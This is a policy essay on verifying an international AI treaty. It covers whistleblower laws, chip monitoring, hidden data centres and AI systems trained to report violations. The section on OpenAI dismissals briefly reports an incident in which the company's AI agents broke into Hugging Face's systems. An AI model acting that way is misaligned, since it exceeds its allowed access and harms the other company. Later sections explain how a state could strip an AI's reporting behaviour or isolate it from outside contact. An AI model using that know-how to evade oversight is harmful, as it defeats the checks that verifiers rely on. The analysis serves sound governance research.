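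Whistleblower protections also appear in a draft of a much broader bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). But Congress could also weaken existing protections. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes a federal draft that would override state laws on AI model development for three years, including California's and similar laws in New York and Illinois. The draft would keep general state laws, so California's older whistleblower law would probably survive, but employees would have fewer violations to report under it.

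### The dismissals at OpenAI

A 2026 dispute at OpenAI shows how little these protections do to settle who is right. In January the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who write as advocates, say almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal is retaliation.

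SB 53 was written partly to make that easier, but it helps only employees whose reports it covers. A concern about child safety is unlikely to meet California's definition of a catastrophic risk. The executive may not be able to make the company prove its reasons unless she also reported a violation of law.

The second dispute began in the autumn, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers two days after its president signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with independent evaluators. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for evaluators investigating a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They dispute this and say they believe their dealings with outsiders were part of their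 jobs. One says he lost the company's trust for talking too much to outside safety organisations. Another says she opened an executive's email by accident, because of an IT error, and reported it within minutes.

This account comes from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), an opinion article by three advocates who see the dismissals as a warning about self-regulation. They may be right, but without the internal records an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI was punishing employees for being candid or enforcing an ordinary confidentiality rule.

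Neither California's SB 53 nor the US federal bill would clearly protect the researchers, even if their account is correct. An outside evaluator is not a government authority or a superior, so telling one about a danger is not a protected report under either. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, wants the federal bill to protect everyone who has access to a system under a written agreement. Evaluators could then safely report their findings to the government, but employees would still have no right to tell evaluators about a danger.

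### Beri and Baker's thirty cases

The AI disputes are too few and too recent to show what makes people report. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied older cases from other industries, drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The 30 cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, and almost three quarters are American. Beri and Baker spent 1.5 to 3 hours reading interviews and press reports on each case and recorded 58 facts about it.

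| Finding | Share of the 30 cases (%) |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motive | at least 87 |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67 |
| Possible grudge among the motives | at least 33 |
| Money among the motives | 27 |
| Sought anonymity | 13 |

Beri and Baker give ranges because some information is missing. They found retaliation in 17 cases and could not rule it out in three others, so the true number in the sample is between 17 and 20. Four people received death threats.

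Half of the whistleblowers first complained inside their organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually went to someone outside it. A verifier might therefore hear from an insider only after the employer has had time to hide the evidence. In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end, it typically lasted about three years, which would be too long under an agreement where a few months of cheating could be decisive.

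The sample may understate the importance of money. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample cannot show how many would have come forward for a reward. Beri and Baker still recommend rewards, partly because of experiments by other researchers. They tried to account for whistleblowers overstating how noble their motives were by comparing several accounts of each case and considering what colleagues who stayed silent stood to gain or lose.

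The sampling is a bigger problem. The lists contain people who became famous, and nearly all of them succeeded in making the truth public. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and think it explains much of the low figure for anonymity, since a person who successfully hides her name is less likely to become famous. The bias could raise or lower the retaliation figure. Brutal dismissals attract news coverage, which would push the figure up, but the sample leaves out everyone whose employer frightened them into silence, which would push it down. With only 30 cases, the figure could be more than 15 points off even if the sample were fair.

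The cases missing from the study, those of people who knew of wrongdoing and kept quiet, matter most for treaty verification. A verifier needs the reporting rate, which is the chance per year that an insider who knows of wrongdoing makes a disclosure that reaches the verifier. The study is good evidence that conscience moves many of those who report, but it doesn't show how many others kept quiet. Suppose 30 people spoke. Their biographies would be equally consistent with 1,000 people having known or only 100, but the share who spoke would be 3% in the first case and 30% in the second.

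### When the government is the violator

Whistleblower protection laws work best when a company is deceiving its own government. If a firm secretly trains a model above a treaty's limit and the government wants to comply, an employee can tell the authorities, who can stop the firm and inform the other side. If the government ordered the training, an employee may be reporting the violation to the people responsible for it.

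California's SB 53 gives an employee a partial way around federal authorities, because she can report to the state's Attorney General, who does not answer to the President. But the law exempts lawful federal activity, so she cannot use its catastrophic-risk provision against a programme that is legal under American law. A programme can be legal in the United States even if it breaks a treaty, because American courts will not enforce many treaties until Congress passes a law to implement them. Lewis Bohn's proposal that each party to a treaty make it a crime to hide violations would help with this problem. SB 53 also has no provision for classified information, and a state cannot authorise anyone to reveal federal secrets.

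The federal bill would protect an employee better while the work is unclassified. It covers any violation of federal law connected with AI, whoever commits it, and she could report to a member of Congress from the opposition. But it protects only "lawful" acts and does not mention classified information. If the project is secret and she tells someone who is not cleared to hear about it, she loses the bill's protection and may face prosecution. A 1998 law does let intelligence employees and contractors take urgent concerns to the intelligence committees of Congress, usually through an inspector general. Such a report can reveal a President's secret to his opponents in Congress, but the law gives her no right to tell a treaty's verifier.

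An official might also tell a contractor to dismiss a whistleblower. The Senate passed a bill against such reprisals in May 2026, according to the Congressional Record (2026), and Newsroom America reported that the bill was on the House's list for 30 November. The bill deals with who ordered the reprisal and does not create a channel for reporting to anyone abroad.

The European rules come closest to what Rotblat wanted, because a French engineer can report a French company to an EU body that the French government does not control. But the AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the directive leaves the protection of classified information to other, mostly national, laws. A government could therefore remove a covert programme from the AI Office's oversight by running it as a defence project.

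Even ordinary commercial secrets are a problem for a treaty. Since 2016 American law has let people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not cover disclosures to international inspectors. Unless Congress changed the law, an engineer who sent a company's chip records to an inspector could face a lawsuit or criminal charges, even though the United States had signed the treaty.

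## What chip monitoring leaves for people to report

Instruments such as power meters can monitor AI chips without relying on engineers, whom secret police can frighten into silence. If instruments could account for every AI chip in the world and everything it computed, a verifier would learn as much in a closed state as in an open one, and would hardly need whistleblowers in either. How close instruments can come to this depends partly on the technology and partly on what the treaty bans.

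### What a verifier has to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into parts. Declared computing must match its description, so that a company that says it trained a certain model on certain data really did so, and it must follow the rules. Known data centres must do no undeclared work. There must also be no hidden data centres or large collections of chips scattered over many sites. If all these conditions hold, the state cannot be breaking the rules on a large scale.

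A state would cheat wherever the verifier checks least well, so the overall probability of detection is roughly the probability of detection there. If a verifier would catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, the overall probability is about 30 per cent, and better sensors at known sites would not raise it.

Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Checking smaller projects would require more precise measurements and intrude more on ordinary computing.

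### Inside known data centres

Chips could keep records. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and that software could make the chip sign a record of the model, code and data behind each result. A related feature, Confidential Computing, could let a verifier test a model without being able to copy it. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. On-chip records would be the most informative evidence, because every other tool observes the chips from outside. But researchers working alone on small budgets have broken leading chip companies' security features, and engineers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips, the usual yardstick for AI hardware, would cost about $120 billion.

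Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly, so traffic that does not fit the declared job suggests they are running a different one. Tapping every connection would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips.

Sensors could measure the chips' power use, which the verifier would compare with what the declared work should need. If the chips draw more, they may also be doing undeclared work. To check that the declared work happened, the verifier would rerun random pieces of it on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. Sensors have a margin of error, however. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and the sensors account for its computing to within 3 per cent, the work of 3,000 chips could go unexplained, which is enough to count as a large project under Baker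 and colleagues' definition.

None of these tools is ready for use against a determined government. Some chips already have secure boot and Confidential Computing, but the current versions are probably not strong enough. Taps and sensors could be added to existing chips, but engineers still have to design devices that both rivals trust, make perhaps millions of them, and work out how to interpret the readings. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought most verification tools needed years of research, although they expected that one design, a secure processor attached to existing chips, could be ready to install in less than two years.

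They also thought that physical access could often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could limit the data flowing between groups of chips, so that each group could still answer users' questions but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. As a cruder last resort, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest cutting the power to a building and continuing to check that it stays off.

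These measures would work under any government that lets inspectors in. A government can refuse, but everyone will see the refusal, and a treaty can count it as a violation. This visibility is a big advantage over human sources. The verifier knows something is wrong when a sensor goes dead, but cannot tell whether engineers who say nothing are frightened or have nothing to report.

### Chips that nobody has located

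Hidden data centres are harder to monitor. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten found that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips could be traced to a named company. Of the rest, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese buyers and 3.36 million to other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

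Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures computing power in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which confirms that the 20.2 million is in the same unit. The missing million could therefore be fewer than 450,000 recent chips.

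Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million as a rough limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That is reasonable for a smuggler but less so for a state. A state could order a company to move some of its chips, even if they were all perfectly traceable. Tracing would still help, because inspectors could compare the chips they find with the company's purchases. The figure is also becoming outdated, because it describes the end of 2025 and Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months.

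Smuggling makes the gap in chip monitoring larger in some countries than in others. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power but a third of China's. American export controls, which gave Chinese buyers a reason to smuggle, explain much of the difference, so China's political system can't account for all of it.

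The evidence for this estimate came largely from American indictments and from journalists, some of whom interviewed sellers in China. Those sellers could talk fairly freely because selling the chips is legal there. They would probably say much less if the buyer were a secret state programme. Trade records depend less on whether people dare to talk. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

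A verifier could also search for the buildings that house the chips. Satellites can detect sites of 10 megawatts or more, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller sites also employ fewer people who could report them. If a state is actively hiding its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

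How much this matters depends on the treaty's limit. The proposals they compare set different limits on training a single model, from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and the times below assume it achieves a third of that in practice.

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Detectable if nobody hides it? | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
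|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes | 8 hours | 11 months |
| 10,000 | Mostly | 3.5 days | 10 years |
| 1,000 | Much harder | 5 weeks | 95 years |
| 100 | Hardly at all | 11 months | 950 years |

A site too small for the satellites to detect would take about a decade to break the rules under the higher ceiling, but could do so in days or weeks under the lower one. The cooling engineer's supposed cold store, with room for 6,000 chips, would take about 16 years under the higher ceiling and six days under the lower. Her report might therefore be unnecessary under a treaty with the higher ceiling but essential under one with the lower.

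This picture is less reassuring under the higher ceiling, for two reasons. Several hidden sites might work together, and the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, 10^24 operations would achieve in a little over six years what takes 10^27 today. A treaty would then have to keep lowering its ceiling, and the sites that matter would keep getting smaller.

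The evidence on detectable size is also limited. The 10,000 figure is based on one open research project, whose software recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may be considerably better at detecting small data centres.

### Banned research on a few chips

A treaty may also ban research that would make AI more capable, but monitoring chips reveals much less about such research. The main evidence is Barnett's (2025) *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, and estimated the computing used to develop each one. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, which fit in a single server. The transformer, the design behind most language models, came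 from experiments on one machine less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which cites the finding, considers clusters of this size effectively undetectable.

Barnett counted only the experiments that appeared in the papers introducing each idea, leaving out failed attempts and many later tests on bigger models, so the computing power actually used was higher. The hardware required for a typical innovation was also roughly doubling in speed each year. He projected that the median would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028, which is still well below the size that satellites reliably detect. Researchers with few chips would probably also use them more carefully than the well-supplied researchers he studied.

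The count does not show how much each innovation contributed. If the half that needed more hardware brought most of the gains, limiting chips would slow progress more than the count alone suggests.

### How far chip controls can answer this

Defenders of chip monitoring can reply that a promising idea needs much more development before it becomes a dangerous system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that extra computing has reliably made AI more capable and also lets researchers test more ideas. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a covert team would eventually need a big cluster. If it used a monitored one, inspectors who reviewed the training code might notice an unfamiliar method.

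Big clusters also need a steady supply of chips, and TSMC is one of several bottlenecks in that supply. Only three firms make the specialised memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that a treaty could track new chips from the factory onwards, or stop production if tracking failed. Part of this supply chain is outside open states. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too. But a modern chip factory is too large and complex to build in secret, so the verifier would at least know where the factories are.

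The reply is convincing for a rogue company or a few academics, who would struggle to get thousands of chips without anyone noticing. It is less convincing for a government, which might already have a hidden cluster or might save up its discoveries and use them after leaving the treaty. The research would then give it a head start even if it had never trained a forbidden model. The size of that head start is uncertain because researchers disagree about how much AI progress depends on large experiments.

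Automation could make verification rely more on monitoring chips and less on people's reports. Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3, and any of them might have noticed a violation. If AI systems do most of the research, a covert project will involve fewer people who could report it, but it will still need chips to run those systems. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that it may not need many, so a verifier would have to monitor nearly every cluster to be confident. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved, including managers and the staff who build and maintain data centres, so a cooling engineer, for example, could still know about a project that employed few programmers.

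### Where the political system still matters

Chip monitoring could make a country's political system nearly irrelevant to verifying a treaty that limits only very large training runs. If the tools worked and inspectors had access, the inspectors could detect a forbidden run at a declared site in a democracy or an autocracy. They could also notice if large numbers of new chips went missing on the way from the factory.

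Chip monitoring could not by itself verify a treaty that set a low ceiling on computing power or banned research. Finding old chips at an undeclared site, or a small team working on forbidden methods, would depend mostly on people and intelligence agencies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* judges whistleblowers and intelligence gathering likely to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. Baker and colleagues point out that even at declared sites, tampering with the monitoring equipment would take people, and one of them might report it.

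Intelligence agencies can make up for some of the missing reports from people in a closed state. But they also rely partly on human sources, whom the state can watch and punish, and other countries may have no way to check what an agency tells them. If the violation is a dozen researchers sharing one server, satellite images and customs records may contain little evidence of it, and the verifier may find out only if one of the researchers is willing to talk.

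## Whistleblower channels designed for an AI treaty

A researcher who is willing to talk still has to reach the verifier without her government noticing. Ordinary privacy tools may not be enough. Tor, for example, hides who is communicating with whom, but it cannot protect someone with a camera above her desk or a computer that the security services have tampered with. Baker and colleagues, who have designed a channel in some detail, therefore want people to report in person.

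### A visit to the verifier

Under this design, the verifier secures its own building, perhaps close to an AI company's offices. Anyone who went there by choice would attract suspicion, so the agreement would require the inspected state to send relevant employees at regular intervals, whether or not they had anything to report. Every visit would last the same amount of time, because an employee who stayed longer would stand out.

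Suppose the agreement also covers firms that build large cooling systems, so the engineer who designed the supposed cold store has to attend. Her firm sends twelve people that month, for twenty minutes each. She first sits at a computer. Her government has loaded it with the declarations that concern her work, here a list of data centres in her region. A representative of each side supervises, but neither can see her screen or keyboard. The verifier also takes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, to confirm that she is reading the same declarations her government made elsewhere.

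She then tells the verifier's staff in private that the list omits a building with 6 megawatts of cooling, and gives them the address. Her colleagues, who know nothing about it, answer the same questions and leave after the same twenty minutes. The verifier can now check satellite pictures and electricity records for that address before it asks for an inspection.

Checking declarations makes the channel useful even to people who don't know they have seen a violation. The engineer may have no idea what the building is for, but she only has to notice that something she worked on is missing from a list.

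Equal visits protect her only partly. If inspectors arrive at the cold store a week later, her government will ask which of the visitors knew about it. If only three of the twelve visitors had seen the drawings, she is one of three suspects. The verifier could wait until more people had visited, or until a satellite picture gave it another reason to inspect, but waiting leaves less time to act on her warning.

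The design also limits what visitors may disclose. The two sides would agree in advance which kinds of violation an employee may describe and which questions the verifier may ask. The engineer could say where the site is, but a programmer could not hand over a model or its code on a memory stick. Companies could ask their staff afterwards whether the verifier had pressed them for trade secrets. This safeguard is risky because an employer who asks about the verifier's questions could easily also ask what the employee disclosed.

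Baker and colleagues think it may be impractical to send everyone from the largest firms, since the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees. They would send mainly the most relevant people and leave the rest to use tools such as Tor, which may be adequate for someone nobody is watching closely. But the time needed for wider coverage may be tolerable. Two twenty-minute visits a year for 100,000 people would take about 67,000 hours and occupy roughly 40 full-time interviewers. Companies would probably object more to the number of people talking to foreigners than to the lost time.

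### Who would know what

The right people to invite depend on the violation. Baker and colleagues list the staff who would probably know about each kind.

| Violation | Staff likely to know |
|---|---|
| False declaration about a known project | Researchers and engineers on the project; specialists who deceive the monitoring equipment |
| Undeclared work at a known data centre | Researchers on the hidden work, or on legitimate work altered to conceal it; data centre managers; the same specialists |
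| Hidden data centre | Researchers who use it; designers, builders, maintenance and security staff; suppliers of chips and power; finance, procurement and legal staff |

Officials and executives who ordered or coordinated the violation would know about it in every case. The last row, on hidden sites, has the widest range of witnesses, which helps because chip monitoring is weakest there. But many of these witnesses would know only that a building exists, and a state that builds in secret is unlikely to put its contractors on the visiting list. The agreement would have to name whole trades, such as firms that install heavy cooling or power equipment, so that the state could not leave out the crucial firm.

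The specialists who could defeat monitoring equipment are a much smaller group. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, counting graduate students, and another put the number in Europe at 200 or more. A verifier could plausibly invite most of them, but it would have more trouble finding their counterparts in a military laboratory that publishes nothing.

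### Interviews

A compulsory interview can reveal a violation even if the person interviewed, unlike a whistleblower, doesn't intend to report it. If two engineers separately describe the same training run and disagree about how long it took, the verifier learns that at least one account is wrong, even though neither engineer wanted to help. Interviews therefore require less courage than whistleblowing, which matters in a closed state. However, they are less effective when people lie well, and a government can rehearse its staff's answers with them beforehand.

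The visits combine the two methods, since attendance is compulsory but disclosure is voluntary. Interviews also have a stronger precedent in existing treaties. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit.

Proposals differ on who else should attend interviews. Scher and Thiergart want interviews held in neutral places, with guarantees of safety for the people interviewed. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead allows a researcher's home state to oversee her interview and guard against misconduct. An official in the room could stop a foreign interviewer from bullying her or trying to extract secrets, but she would be very unlikely to report her government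 in front of him. Such an interview is a poor substitute for a private meeting, though the verifier might still catch a careless lie by comparing her answers with other people's.

Better lie detection would make interviews more valuable by helping inspectors find out who is hiding a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists research into it as an option, though scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening staff. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing the technology because governments could abuse it. Their concern is reasonable, since secret police could use the same technology to identify whistleblowers.

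### Protection under the draft treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets out legal protections in Article X but does not include equal-length visits. The protections cover employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers, public officials and anyone else with material information, along with relatives and close associates who help them or are in danger because of them. The cooling engineer would clearly qualify, but she would have to act in good faith and offer credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation, or about another activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction.

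States would have to prevent retaliation, which the draft defines to include dismissal, harassment, prosecution, imprisonment and restrictions on movement. Contracts that forbid protected reports would be void. The treaty's technical body would run secure channels that people could use anonymously, and each state would set up domestic channels connected to them. The draft also provides for asylum. Mistreating a whistleblower, or revealing her identity without authorisation, would violate the treaty, and the other parties could respond with extra monitoring or sanctions.

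This protection goes well beyond nuclear practice. Scher and colleagues note that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or its inspection agreements protects an informant from her own government. The protection also covers contractors, which California's SB 53 does not.

Enforcement would be hard, though. If the police arrest the engineer for tax evasion, the verifier can't object without confirming that she was a whistleblower, which the police may only suspect. If she reported anonymously, the verifier may not know that the woman in prison was its source.

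Two other provisions of Article X weaken the channel. One requires the technical body to pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. A report about a hidden Chinese site would therefore go to Beijing as well as Washington. The body could remove the engineer's name under the article's confidentiality rules, but the details might still identify her, and the government would know to move the chips. The other provision requires consensus in an executive council before a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no state has ever used the procedure. Both faults look fixable if the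 two governments would accept changes to the text. The drafters could exempt whistleblowers' reports from automatic sharing and take away the accused state's vote.

### Whistleblowers in Scher's catalogue

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher, one of the drafters, lists 28 ways to check a ban on AI research. Eight target covert projects, and whistleblowers rank first among these, ahead of intelligence gathering and interviews. The ranking is an informal judgement of both benefits and drawbacks. Whistleblower channels rank high partly because they are cheap, need no new technology and intrude very little on privacy, so their first place does not mean they would usually catch a violator.

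Some of the other methods would help the channel. Leaders could declare publicly that joining a covert project is a serious offence even under orders, and urge people to report such projects. In 1973 the head of the CIA ordered all its employees to report activities outside the agency's charter, which shows that even a secret service can issue such an instruction. Inspectors could also teach researchers the rules and how to report violations.

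Sting operations, also on the list, might do the opposite. In a sting, agents would pretend to recruit for a secret project and catch researchers who agreed to join. Researchers who knew that some recruiters were fake might wonder whether the person offering a confidential channel was fake too.

### Chosen visitors and loyal staff

Baker and colleagues themselves say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes are, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic, because the inspected state has enormous power over its own staff. It can hide the violation from any staff who will visit the verifier, give the secret work only to loyal people, or threaten their families. It could even threaten to punish everyone who knew, so that anonymity would protect nobody. They conclude that such programmes can help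 in open fields, such as academic research in open societies, but not with militaries or secret government projects.

Baker and colleagues address part of this objection. To stop a state from hiding the relevant people, they would have the verifier look through publications and social media, test whether visitors know what their supposed jobs require, and compare the number of visitors with the number of people such work normally takes. Any impostors the state sent would know about the deception, so they would be potential whistleblowers too.

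That works well when the verifier knows that a team exists. An AI company that normally has 60 people working on training cannot easily send 20 and claim that they are the whole team. But nobody has to send a team that the state has never declared. The verifier might notice that well-known researchers had stopped publishing, which Rotblat hoped his registers of scientists would reveal, but a government could staff the project with recent graduates who had never published.

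Employee loyalty is an even harder problem. Baker and colleagues suggest training, a workplace culture that approves of reporting, and rewards, but admit these may not overcome a determined effort to divide up the work and select loyal people. In China, where passing state secrets to foreigners is a serious crime, even an employee who disliked the project would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

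Harack and colleagues consider a version that would protect the visitor better and give the state less to fear. Each visitor would answer one yes-or-no question, and both sides would see only the combined result for a large group. Nobody could tell who had said yes, and almost no secrets could leak. But the same lack of detail would make the channel less useful for finding a hidden data centre, because a single yes among 300 answers would give the verifier no address to inspect and no way to rule out a mistake or a malicious answer.

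The inspected state also has to agree to these arrangements. Baker and colleagues think governments that would never accept spying may accept a formal programme as legitimate. Harack and colleagues doubt that states would accept thorough interviews about matters central to their security, because staff might reveal other secrets. The design therefore looks most promising for commercial AI companies, whose employees already change jobs and talk to outsiders. A company that hid a training run from its own government would face a real risk of exposure. A government that had to borrow much of a company's staff might face the same risk, but if it used a small military team, the visits would probably reveal little.

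### How many people would know

Developing a large AI model has so far involved many people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three model families, and Scher and colleagues collected figures for several others.

| Model | Developer | Listed contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Google DeepMind | 1,254 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 529 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 287 |
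| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 199 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 168 |

Companies differ in whom they list, and most lists probably leave out builders, maintenance workers and suppliers. Still, the three Chinese models have the shortest lists. If that reflects smaller teams, China, where insiders have more to fear, would also have fewer insiders per project.

These numbers may also overstate how many people a covert project would need. OpenAI described 85 of the 287 contributors to GPT-4 as core. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, and report a common belief that only a few hundred people are critical to progress. David Luan, then the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. A small field is easier for a verifier to interview,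 though a government can also vet and watch its members more easily.

Automation is likely to reduce the number further. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* reports that in 2026 the leading companies were trying to automate their own researchers' work, though people were still important to that work. The paper predicts that AI systems will be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

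The remaining witnesses would then be mostly officials, builders and suppliers, and their number would depend on the size of the project. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models a developer that spreads its training over many small sites connected by ordinary internet lines. No site has more computing power than 16 H100 chips, the limit above which the MIRI draft requires monitoring. Two such sites, with about $1.6 million of hardware in total, could exceed the draft's limit of 10^24 operations within two years. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 4,700 sites and $3.8 billion.

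A government could probably run two small sites with a handful of trusted people, and it would not need anyone to design a large cooling system. Thousands of sites would require buyers, installers and landlords in many places, even if AI systems did all the research. Rahman recommends whistleblowing as one countermeasure, and it seems much better suited to the larger operation. Under a treaty with a low ceiling on training, automation could leave a verifier with almost no potential whistleblowers.

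### AI systems as reporters

If AI systems replace human researchers, they could perhaps replace human whistleblowers too. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train automated AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A copy of such a system would be present wherever the work was done, and police could not pressure it by threatening relatives, as they can with a human whistleblower.

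Most related proposals would have an AI system refuse to help break a treaty, but not report the attempt. *Mind The Gap* (2026) describes an idea by Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi for "treaty-following AI", which would obey its users except when an action would break a particular treaty. It would set aside computing time to work out whether an action was legal before taking it. A refusal might slow a covert project, but only the people running the project would know about it unless the system also sent a message to the verifier.

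Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whistleblowing and the machine* that machines should report wrongdoing, including by the companies that make them. Under their proposal, an institution would screen each report, check that the evidence does not contradict it, and conceal which system sent it. These checks are meant to guard against false reports, including those that people manipulate the system into making. A report would normally go first to the company's compliance department, and to an auditor or regulator only if the matter was urgent or the company failed to act. That order would be dangerous for a treaty because the company might be the violator, so a treaty would have to treat every suspected violation as urgent.

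The main objection is that the developer controls the system. Slavkovik and colleagues note that a system's producer can monitor and modify its behaviour and internal workings. Producers also have reasons not to build in a reporting function, including the cost and the risk that an attacker could use it to extract secrets. Even a cooperative developer could not promise that the function would work. MIRI's *Summary* of its earlier verification research favours adding a rule against violating international agreements to the written specifications that developers use in training. But it calls such specifications far from reliable, and says no defence yet stops a determined attacker who has a copy of the model from getting around them. A government could also run the model on computers with no outside connection, so that the model could not send a report to anyone outside.

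Baker and colleagues accept that people could remove the reporting behaviour or never install it, but reply that whoever did this could become a whistleblower. That could be an obstacle at a large company, where many people work on each change to a model. But a covert government project might need only two or three engineers to retrain a stolen or openly published model, and the government could choose them for their loyalty.

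## Leaks that exposed secret programmes in democracies

A government that picks its staff for loyalty is relying on all of them to stay silent. In open states, staff have talked often enough that many people assume these states can't keep a large secret. Four well-known disclosures partly support this assumption, since someone talked in each case, but even the quickest took about four years.

| Programme | Began | Exposed | People who knew | Who told whom | What the state did to them | What changed |
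|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's nuclear weapons | 1950s | October 1986 | Probably hundreds | Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, told a British newspaper | Kidnapped him and jailed him for 18 years | Outside estimates of the arsenal rose; no known change to the programme |
| US warrantless surveillance | October 2001 | December 2005 | Over 500 by June 2002; 3,033 by January 2007 | Nearly a dozen officials told the *New York Times* | Apparently charged nobody; a court censured one lawyer | Moved under court orders in 2007; Congress wrote new rules in 2007 and 2008 |
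| US bulk collection of phone records | October 2001 | June 2013, with documents | No reliable total | Edward Snowden, a contractor, told journalists | Charged him with three crimes | Congress ended it in 2015 |
| US germ-defence projects | 1997 | September 2001 | Unknown | Unnamed officials told the *New York Times* | No known prosecution | The CIA had already ended its project; a planned anthrax experiment was still under review |

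### Israel's underground factory

Vanunu worked in an underground plutonium separation plant at Dimona, Israel's nuclear centre in the Negev desert. The centre laid him off in 1985, and he moved to Australia with 57 photographs he had taken inside, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Vanunu Affair*. The Sunday Times' *Revealed* (1986) used his evidence to report that the factory had been making warheads for 20 years. According to MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986), nuclear scientists who questioned him closely concluded that Israel had built at least 100 weapons and perhaps 200. Experts had already suspected much of this, but few had thought the arsenal was so large.

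Vanunu was already a prisoner when the article appeared on 5 October. According to a BBC account in the Macau Daily Times, an agent of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had befriended him in London and lured him to Rome on 30 September, where Mossad kidnapped him, drugged him and sent him to Israel on a freighter. Jewish Currents' *The Nuclear Whistle-Blower* reports that he spent 18 years in prison, 11 of them in solitary confinement, and that since his release in 2004 the police have often rearrested him for breaking restrictions on his speech and movement.

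Israel has an independent press and competitive elections, but on nuclear weapons it behaved much like a closed state. Military censors controlled what Israeli newspapers could print about them, and a court tried Vanunu in secret. He made his disclosure through a foreign newspaper and left the country to do so because he thought it would be safer. Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he did not expose a violation of it. Had Israel been a member, his proof would have reached its rivals about two decades too late.

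### The story the New York Times held back

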